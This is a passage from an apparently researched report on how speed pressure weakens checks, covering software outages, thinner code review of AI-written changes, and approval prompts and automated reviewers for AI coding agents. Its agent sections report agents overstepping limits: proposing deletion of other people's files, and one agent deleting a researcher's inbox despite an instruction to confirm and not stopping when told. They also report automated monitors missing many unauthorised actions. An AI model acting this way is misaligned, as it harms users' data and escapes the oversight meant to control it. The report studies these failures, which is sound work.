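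Existing tests may also fail to reach the code that agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 PRs and found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python PRs, they ran none of the changed lines. Agents often added tests, but these increased coverage in only 22.5% of the Python PRs that contained both code and tests. These figures include no comparison with human PRs, so coverage may be just as low for human changes. When tests run few or none of the changed lines, a passing build is weak evidence that the change works.

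These studies describe the code and its tests but do not record why an agent chose a particular test, so they cannot show whether pressure for speed influenced the choice.

### Human review when output doubles

Higher output can also weaken human review of each change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI involvement. The rate for those with detected AI involvement was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review may therefore explain most of the gap.

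The review rate was below 30% for a group the researchers call "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written PRs, the group's rate was about 50%, already lower than other contributors', so AI cannot account for the whole difference. The study did not record speed as a reason.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (PRs) at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer made pressure for output explicit by setting a goal of using AI to double merged PRs per engineer within twelve months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

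This did not lead to a visible collapse in quality. The share of PRs that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging an AI-written PR. The median PR grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller changes.

Review did become thinner:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
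|---|---|---|
| PRs with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| PRs with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of PRs grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. By these figures, the number of PRs that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many PRs without comment as before. A reviewer may read a PR carefully and approve it without comment, so this increase does not prove that reviewers looked less closely.

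The steady share of reverts is only partly reassuring. He and colleagues call it a coarse measure because it misses defects that developers repair in other ways and code that becomes harder to maintain. The number of reverts per developer still rose, though more slowly than the number of PRs. AI reviewers may have caught some of the mistakes that people would otherwise have found, but the study did not measure how well they did so.

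The company recorded its wish for higher output, but the study contains no recorded decision to accept fewer written comments in exchange. The researchers attribute the decline in comments to a shortage of reviewers. Late in the study, the company deliberately changed its process and began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic approval. The decline in comments seems to have been more gradual, and the company could not detect it by counting merged PRs, its chosen measure of success. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer.

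## Software updates that went out without staged checks

A change can pass every test before merging and still fail on real traffic, so large online companies usually release new software in stages. The new version goes to a few machines first, and the company halts or reverses the release if they fail. Those first machines get only after-the-fact monitoring, but for the rest a staged release is a pre-execution check, because the change cannot reach them until it has run elsewhere without trouble.

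In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) describes how Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, released new software in stages. The software went first to a location that served only employees, then to one that handled a little traffic from non-paying customers. It then went to three locations with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the whole world. The full release took hours or days.

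Security companies cannot always wait that long. Once someone publishes a way to attack a common program, attackers can copy it, and customers need protection before they have had time to repair their own systems. Companies therefore keep a faster route for urgent changes, which usually carries configuration, meaning settings and data that the existing software reads. Cloudflare's route, Quicksilver, delivered 99% of changes to every machine worldwide within 2.29 seconds. Most of the changes that caused the outages below were routine but went out by a fast route anyway.

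### Cloudflare, July 2019

Cloudflare's web application firewall inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks those that match its rules for recognising attacks. Staff had handled 476 changes to these rules in 60 days, about one every three hours. Cloudflare let these changes skip the staged process so that it could respond quickly to threats, and its written procedure allowed even a non-emergency rule to go everywhere at once.

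Some weeks before the outage, engineers rewrote part of the firewall to make it use less processor time. In doing so, they mistakenly removed a protection against excessive processor use by regular expressions, the patterns that software uses to search text.

On 2 July an engineer released a rule with a badly written pattern. Part of it amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The software has to try many ways of dividing the text between the first two "anythings", so the number of steps grows much faster than the length of the text. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps to match "x=x" and 555 to match the same text with 20 x's after the equals sign, which is about seven times as long but takes 24 times as many steps.

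| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | The engineer merged the rule after approval |
| 13:37 | The automatic tests ran, and the rule passed |
| 13:42 | The rule went out worldwide |
| 13:45 | The first alert arrived |
| 14:00 | Staff identified the firewall as the cause |
| 14:02 | They proposed switching it off worldwide |
| 14:07 | A team member switched it off |
| 14:09 | Traffic returned to normal |
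| 14:52 | The repaired firewall was back on worldwide |

Visitors to sites that used Cloudflare saw error pages for 27 minutes. During the outage, a manager told Graham-Cumming that the network had lost 80% of its traffic.

The rule was not urgent. Cloudflare was releasing it in a trial mode that examined real traffic without blocking any, to count its false positives and false negatives. But the software still had to run the rule's pattern on every request. The tests had confirmed that the firewall blocked and allowed the right requests, but they had not measured how much processor time it used.

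Other safeguards slowed the recovery. Employees logged in to internal systems through Cloudflare's own products, which were down, and some had lost their access because they seldom used the control panel. Staff had to use a bypass that few had practised. Reversing the rule in the normal way would have required building the whole firewall twice.

Cloudflare restored the lost protection and inspected all 3,868 firewall rules for similar patterns. It planned to measure each rule's performance during testing and to adopt pattern-matching software with a guaranteed limit on running time. It also promised to release firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks, when it could still release them instantly.

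Cloudflare had deliberately exempted firewall rules from staged release to save time, and said so openly. It removed the processor protection by accident, during a rewrite meant to improve efficiency. Knight Capital had lost its order counter in 2005 through a similar accident.

### The outages of November and December 2025

Six years later, Quicksilver could still send changes to Cloudflare's internal configuration to the whole network within seconds, and two of these changes caused outages less than three weeks apart. Cloudflare's 2019 promise covered only new firewall rules, which were one of the many kinds of data sent through Quicksilver. Neither change was a new firewall rule, so these outages do not prove that Cloudflare broke its promise.

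Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November to a file that helps its software tell human visitors from bots. A system rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it across the company's network, because the people who run hostile bots change tactics quickly. That morning, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, accepted at most 200 entries and normally used about 60. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the proxy crashed.

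Cloudflare's 200-entry limit was itself a check. It existed partly for speed, because a fixed maximum let the proxy reserve memory in advance. The check correctly detected a bad file, but the engineers had not written code to handle that result safely, so the proxy stopped working.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this did not protect customers, because the next system sent each bad file to everyone at once. It also made the fault harder to find. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff first suspected an attack. Core traffic was largely back by 14:30, about three hours after the failures began, although Cloudflare's later repair plan lists the outage as two hours and ten minutes.

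On 5 December, engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. This required the firewall to hold more of each request in memory, and they released that change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which could not release changes gradually. This triggered a bug in the older proxy that had gone unnoticed for years.

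A short first stage might have prevented all three outages. In July 2019 and December 2025, alerts came about three minutes after the change went out. In November 2025, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic. An alarm may take longer when only a few machines are failing, and a file that changes every five minutes leaves little time for testing. Even so, a first stage of several minutes would probably have exposed these faults, and it would have slowed the updates much less than a release lasting days.

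### Whether Cloudflare finished the repairs

After the November outage, Cloudflare began extending staged release to configuration changes. It believed this work would have reduced the damage in December, but had not finished it by then. In its repair plan of 19 December, Cloudflare conceded that near-instant deployment was "rarely necessary" and promised to finish the work by the end of March 2026.

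The repair work then caused an outage of its own. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff removed these by hand on request until engineers wrote a program to do it automatically. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the program should have requested only the addresses awaiting removal. Its request left a value blank, so the server returned every customer's addresses, and the program began deleting them all.

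In 50 minutes, the software withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare. An engineer stopped it before it withdrew the rest. Cloudflare was building a staged system for this kind of data but had not yet put it into use. The timeline shows full recovery just over five hours after the withdrawals began, although Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes.

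Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that the repairs were complete, about a month after the deadline. According to Cloudflare, teams whose products handle customer traffic now release configuration in monitored stages, using a new tool called Snapstone that can automatically reverse a bad change. The company also created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April. AI reviewers flag code that breaks the company's new engineering rules, and a flagged change needs an extra human review.

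Cloudflare therefore appears to have kept most of its promise. The December plan covered "any configuration change", but the May announcement says internal changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases" and doesn't list the exceptions. Engineers also have to recognise that a type of configuration is risky before they add it to Snapstone. In 2025 they thought it was harmless to turn off a testing tool, and a similar misjudgement could still leave a risky type of configuration out.

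### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers. Like Cloudflare, it had a slow way to release updates and a fast one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how new versions of the software went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates about new threats were not released in these stages, and customers had no similar control over them.

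At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a threat update that crashed Windows computers. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but The Hacker News (2024) reported that it had already disabled millions of devices. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows installations of CrowdStrike's software were online again.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a definition file that allowed a certain kind of threat update to use 21 pieces of information, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The fault stayed hidden because the tests and the first updates accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. One of the July updates required a particular value there. The software tried to read a 21st item, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

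A bounds check would have prevented the crash. It confirms that a list is long enough before the program reads an item from it, so the program can reject a faulty update instead of crashing. CrowdStrike's program had no such check at this point in its code. The company ran a separate validator on every update before release, but the validator also assumed that the list would have 21 items, so it approved the faulty update.

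CrowdStrike released the update because the original tests had passed, staff trusted the validator, and earlier updates of this kind had worked. But none of those updates had used the 21st position, so their success was no evidence that using it was safe. A brief trial on the company's own Windows computers would very probably have revealed the fault, because computers crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity.

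CrowdStrike released the update as part of regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques. It later began releasing threat updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It added a bounds check on 25 July, six days after the crash.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. A program called Service Control checks requests from those companies' programs against policies and quotas (limits on how much each customer can use). A new quota check in Service Control caused a worldwide outage, according to Google's full incident report, which is reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer.

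Google released the new check region by region from 29 May. But the faulty code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, so the code was never tested in any region. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, so it crashed everywhere, restarted and crashed again.

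Google had not put the new check behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on for a few projects at a time. It believed a flag would have exposed the fault during testing. It had an emergency switch for turning off the new code, and engineers finished applying it within 40 minutes. In the largest affected region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. According to Google (2025), the whole incident lasted three hours. The company took about an hour to post its first public report because the outage had also brought down its status page.

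Releasing the code in stages was not enough, because the data that triggered the fault went out all at once. Google promised to copy such data gradually, even where the business needs almost instant updates.

### Removed, exempted or never built

These incidents all involve speed, but the companies did not lose every protection because of it.

| Missing protection | Why it was missing | Evidence about speed |
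|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's processor protection, 2019 | Engineers removed it by mistake | The rewrite was meant to save processor time, but the removal was accidental |
| Cloudflare's staged release of firewall rules, 2019 | The procedure exempted them | Cloudflare gave speed as the reason |
| Cloudflare's staged release of other configuration, 2025 | Cloudflare had not extended it to configuration | Cloudflare valued the speed of this route |
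| CrowdStrike's staged release of threat updates, 2024 | The fast route had no stages | CrowdStrike designed the updates for "operational speed", but did not say this was why it left out the stages |
| CrowdStrike's bounds check, 2024 | Engineers had not built it | None |
| Google's gradual copying of policy data, 2025 | The system copied data almost instantly | Google cited a business need for fast updates |
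| Google's feature flag and error handling, 2025 | Engineers had not added them to the new check | None |

The processor protection was the only missing check that had once existed. The companies reported building fast routes without staged release, then using them for changes that could have waited. None reported deliberately removing a working check to save time.

The missing bounds check is at least as likely to have been an oversight as a choice made for speed. CrowdStrike described its matching software as "highly optimized", but comparing a position with the length of a list takes very little time, and the company did not give performance as a reason for the omission.

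### Failing open or failing closed

When Service Control crashed, Google rejected requests it could not check, so the system in effect failed closed. Engineers restored service by bypassing the faulty quota check. Google then decided to split Service control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can still go through when a check breaks.

Failing open is easy to defend for quotas. If a quota check stops working for an hour, some customers may use more than their share, and Google can probably limit them later. But the same layer of Google's systems also checks that requests are authorised. If that check failed open, a stranger might be able to read or delete a customer's data. Google's plan does not specify which checks should fail open, but separating them would let the company choose differently for each.

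Whether a broken check should let every request through (fail open) or block every request (fail closed) depends on how common dangerous requests are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a share *p* of requests is dangerous, letting a dangerous request through does harm *h*, and blocking a harmless one does harm *c*. While the check is broken, failing open does an average harm of *p* × *h* per request, and failing closed does (1 − *p*) × *c*. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, failing open is better unless a dangerous request does more than 9,999 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. Exceeding a quota is unlikely to be that harmful, but deleting a company's database could be.

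The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same while the check is broken. Attackers may change that, because someone who can crash a firewall, or who notices that it has crashed, has good reason to attack before it recovers. This makes failing open riskier for a security check than for a quota.

Failing open is also harder to notice. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes, when customers' requests were failing around the world. If the quota check had failed open, those requests would have gone through as usual, and only someone monitoring the check would have known. A check that fails open needs its own alarm, or a temporary fault can leave it disabled without anyone noticing.

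Staff can also decide to let traffic through during an emergency, as Cloudflare did when it switched off its firewall in 2019. This ended the outage but left customers without the firewall for 45 minutes, though Cloudflare's other protections kept running. The people responsible knew the firewall was off and were working to restore it.

When a new configuration fails, Cloudflare's systems now fall back first on the last one that worked, an approach the company planned in December 2025 and calls "fail stale". This would have kept the bot-detection software running in November 2025. The old version may lack protection against the newest attacks, and it does not help if the checking program itself is faulty. If no earlier version is available, the systems fail open or closed, as staff have decided in advance for each case.

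Letting a system continue with a wrong default can also cause harm. During the November outage, Cloudflare's older proxy kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away many real people, much as if the proxy had failed closed.

Google Cloud (2026) reported that a later configuration change, on 27 February, disrupted the safety filter behind all its Gemini models, and customers saw more errors for nearly two hours. The filter seems to have failed closed, since customers got errors instead of unfiltered answers, though Google did not say whether it had designed the system to do this. Google promised compulsory validation during releases and better alerts, but did not propose letting requests bypass the filter. It is reasonable to treat the filter differently from quotas, because Google can correct excess usage later but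 cannot take back a harmful answer that someone has already read.

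## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Google could have stopped their bad updates with automatic checks. The usual check on an AI coding agent has been a person who reads each command the agent proposes and approves or rejects it. Waiting for approval is slow, and developers have several ways to avoid it. The software can record every click, so its makers can count how often people skip this check.

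### How an agent asks permission

A coding agent combines an AI model with a program called a harness. The model cannot act on a computer directly, so it writes a request, such as a command to delete a folder. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a session may run to hundreds of these steps, and that the agent has the user's rights to read, change and delete files.

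At an approval prompt, the harness shows the user a requested command and waits for an answer before running it, so a rejected command never runs. Vendors also offer faster options, and users can combine some of them. The examples below are from Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. *Run modes* lists Cursor's options.

| Arrangement | What happens to a proposed command | Examples |
|---|---|---|
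| Manual approval | A person approves or rejects it | Claude Code's Manual mode |
| Standing allow-rules | It runs at once if it matches a rule, such as "any command that starts with python" | Cursor's Allowlist |
| Isolated environment (a sandbox) | It runs inside a boundary that limits its access to files and the network, and the agent must ask to go further | Codex's Default mode |
| Automated reviewer | A second AI model allows or blocks it | Claude Code's auto mode, Auto-review in Codex and Cursor |
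| No checks | It runs at once | Claude Code's bypass mode, Codex's Full Access, Cursor's Run Everything |

Even a careful reader can miss a danger, because an approval prompt shows the text of a command and not its effects. Zhong and colleagues describe a malicious component that secretly reads the user's private login key during an ordinary command to build a program, and the prompt for that command would look harmless.

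The faster arrangements have their own weaknesses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices reduce interruptions but silently widen what the agent may do. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, many harnesses offer to run the command outside it. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off altogether.

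### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The 93% figure below comes from its post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the rest come from a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Share | Of what | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Permission prompts | Approved them |
| 93% | Permission prompts, in the earlier post | Approved them |
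| 61% | Plans that Claude presented for approval | Accepted them |
| 25% | Interactive sessions | Started with permission checks bypassed |
| 62% | Users | Had bypassed checks, or had chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 49.5% | Active users of the command-line version in June 2026 | Had made their own rule to allow shell commands |

Anthropic does not give the number of prompts, sessions or users behind these percentages. It also does not explain the difference between 93% and 97%. The two figures may cover different periods or have been counted differently.

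Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but the figure alone can't establish that, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which cannot get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it examines. The figure for plans is slightly more informative, since the same users do reject some plans. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, while few care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

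The 62% includes anyone who ever chose "don't ask again" for a single shell command, which may have been harmless. The 25% is stronger evidence that people removed a safety check, because bypass mode turns the prompts off. Some bypass-mode sessions may have run on isolated machines with nothing valuable to damage, but Anthropic does not say how many.

Many of the allow-rules are very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is "essentially equivalent in practice" because a script can do almost anything a typed command can. If these are percentages of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who made a rule has largely switched the check off. The share of users who had written their own rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

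The security company UpGuard (2026) found fewer broad rules than Anthropic did when it examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python script and 22.2% allowed the agent to delete files without asking. Only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding anything. UpGuard counted files, whereas Anthropic's figure includes a developer with ten projects even if only one has a broad rule. UpGuard also collected its files months earlier, and developers who publish a settings file that most people keep private may not be typical.

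UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience ahead of security. That is plausible, but a settings file does not show why a user added a rule. Claude Code offers to add a rule when a user keeps approving similar commands, and UpGuard notes that the suggested rule can be broad. Some users may have just accepted the suggestion, and the rule stays in the file until someone removes it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

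People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions chose it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 9% among more experienced users.

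Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the data, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users watch for danger:

- A user who approves each step can correct the agent by rejecting a command. Without prompts, the same correction requires an interruption, so interruptions could rise even if the user paid no more attention.
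- The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons Anthropic listed.
- People who dislike handing over control may stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

Even the experienced users did not intervene in about 91% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summed up the result by saying that these users "don't intervene much more often".

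If Anthropic is right about the shift, these users now monitor agents' actions after the fact instead of checking them before they run. This works well for mistakes they can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible on the separate service through which other companies use its models. A model made that estimate from limited information, but the estimate suggests that a check could focus on a small minority of actions.

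### Other agents and other users

OpenAI has published figures for Codex, but not the rate at which people approve its prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted someone in manual mode, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and asked the user about the other three.

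Being interrupted three times instead of 720 saves a lot of time. Trębacz and colleagues write that the alternative was often worse than a careful human check, because frustrated users switch to Full Access, approve commands they do not fully understand, or write overly permissive rules. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", but the company gives no percentage.

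In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about agents from several vendors, asking how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they did so often or very often for at least one type. By type, the rate ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

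Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so (70% compared with 43%), and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

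The sample was not random, and 79% of respondents used Claude Code, so the survey is not fully independent of Anthropic's figures. Eighty percent of respondents used agents to finish tasks faster, which makes speed a more likely reason for skipping a particular prompt but does not prove it.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and told them they were taking part in a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the study concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

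The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so adding their judgement to the reviewer's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

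The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the planted prompt at random.

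The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose own database is at stake. Being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual, but probably not enough to offset this difference.

Anthropic also sells the reviewer that performed so well, and reported the experiment in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. It did not publish the list of commands. Every command was clearly dangerous, and a command unrelated to the task may be especially easy to catch for a reviewer that checks whether an action fits the user's request. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that the reviewer is better than constant human approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through.

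People did much better in a smaller experiment with a different design. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. In one group, 34 participants approved or rejected each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked those seven actions 59.6% of the time.

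Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third concerned something the participant had not asked for, so suspicion was often justified. Participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want to control. The tester experiment is good evidence that people miss rare dangers in a long series of technical prompts, but 13.6% is not a general measure of human attention.

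Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers have limited attention, and that one asked five times will read more closely than one asked three hundred times. But another group in Yan's study, who set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach despite seeing about 11 prompts instead of 18. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside its task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Perhaps having written the rules made them feel protected, though Yan did not test that explanation. The difference between 11 and 18 prompts is too small to show what happens after hundreds.

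### The automated reviewer becomes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. People who had set a different default kept it, and large organisations and users of Anthropic's API still had to choose auto mode themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 later made auto mode the default on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

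Anthropic gave speed as one reason for auto mode, which it said would let the agent work for longer without stopping. It reported that users on business plans who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, though they may have been busier developers to begin with. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers, who also wanted to avoid waiting. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, said "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time". Before auto mode existed, Zhou had built a similar tool that used a small AI model to approve routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

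Whether the change weakens protection depends on what a user did before. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a saved setting or a choice made at the start of a session overrides the built-in default, so people who bypass all checks can continue to, though Anthropic may ask them once whether they want to switch. Users who kept the prompts but wrote very broad allow-rules gain some protection, because auto mode sets those rules aside and sends the commands to the reviewer. But Anthropic conceded in its earlier post that the new mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action by hand. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on.

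Some customers already keep the slower manual check for work where a mistake would affect other people. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the business software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Zhou does the same before posting reviews of colleagues' code.

Anthropic also reported data from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison favours auto mode, but users chose the modes themselves. If people switch to manual approval for dangerous work, as Kunsman does, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the human check is better. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, which a model graded, so they do not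 measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

Anthropic made this change openly and gave its reasons. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the reviewer uses, which removed one reason to turn the reviewer off.

### Why an independent test found more misses

Four months before the change, researchers outside Anthropic had tested the same reviewer by giving Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not (Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). The reviewer let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported based on 52 real cases from its own staff.

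Edits to files inside the project skip the reviewer, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. This exemption explains only a small part of the gap, because the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it examined.

The choice of tasks matters more. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three products in November on the same 128 tasks. They describe a request to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. The correct answer allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved.

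Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). Of these 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules and tested the same actions again, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26%, so most of the original misses were due to missing information. The commands in Anthropic's tests were dangerous however they were interpreted, which is probably why Claude Code's reviewer did much better there.

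Vague requests are common in real work, so the high rates are still concerning. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they intervened because an agent had changed more than they requested. Human approvers also have an advantage in these cases because they made the request and know whose files they meant. Neither study measured how often people would have caught the same actions, so the results do not show that manual approval would have been safer.

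The miss rates are also a poor measure of how much damage each agent does. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 unauthorised actions, while Codex's proposed 84. Thirteen of Claude Code's 128 tasks and 54 of Codex's produced changes outside the user's limits. When the requests stated the limits from the start, none of the agents proposed an unauthorised action.

### Damage without an approval step

Unlike a check that makes the agent wait, an instruction to ask first can be ignored. Yan recounts that an AI safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

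The researcher had asked for confirmation, but only through an instruction the model could fail to follow. They had not given up a check to save time. An enforced approval step would have held back the first deletion until they answered. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and in 56 of them the model had likewise not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the harness had shortened a long session and removed the instruction from the model's context. People chose to report these cases, so they cannot show how often agents cause damage.

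Users can also lose an approval step without meaning to. In a Cursor forum post, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a developer who allowed only listed commands reported that the setting kept changing to automated review, and that commands then ran without approval, including one that deleted a database. Another user complained in *Run mode not respected* that Cursor's approval prompt included a pre-ticked box that turned on automated review for all later work. A user in a hurry could easily miss that box, which might explain the first report, but neither post establishes this. Both accounts are unconfirmed. If they are accurate, a design meant to reduce prompts removed a check that these users had deliberately kept.

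### Filters that teams drop because they are slow

The figures above mostly concern prompts, which are slow because a person has to respond. An automatic filter may add only a moment, so the figures do not show how often companies remove such filters from finished AI products because of the delay.

OpenAI says that friction drives users to Full Access, and Anthropic says that tiresome prompts were pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing checks entirely. Neither company measures this effect, for example by counting the teams that removed a filter to save time. Both sell an automated reviewer as the remedy, which gives them a reason to emphasise the problem.

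The clearest documented example of skipping a check partly for speed is Anthropic's decision to exempt edits inside a project from classifier review. Anthropic wrote that routine coding therefore "doesn't pay classifier latency", and added that developers can review such edits afterwards through version control. Anthropic built this exemption into the classifier's design and explained it publicly, rather than removing a check that was already working.

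People can turn against a filter because of how much usage it consumes, not only because it slows them down. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer asked whether it was possible to disable the automated reviewer, which accounted for a surprisingly large share of their usage. Reliably measuring how often teams drop filters for speed would require records of which filters each product had used, when someone turned them off and why. Companies seldom publish such records, so the evidence remains anecdotal.

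## How often checks are removed, and why removal goes unnoticed

No industry keeps a full record of the checks its members have removed. The best available rate in each field therefore measures something narrower.

| Field | Best available rate | Who produced it, and how | Evidence that speed was the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading | Naked access carried 38% of US share trading in 2009 | Aite Group, from market participants and its own estimates | Strong: speed was an openly stated attraction |
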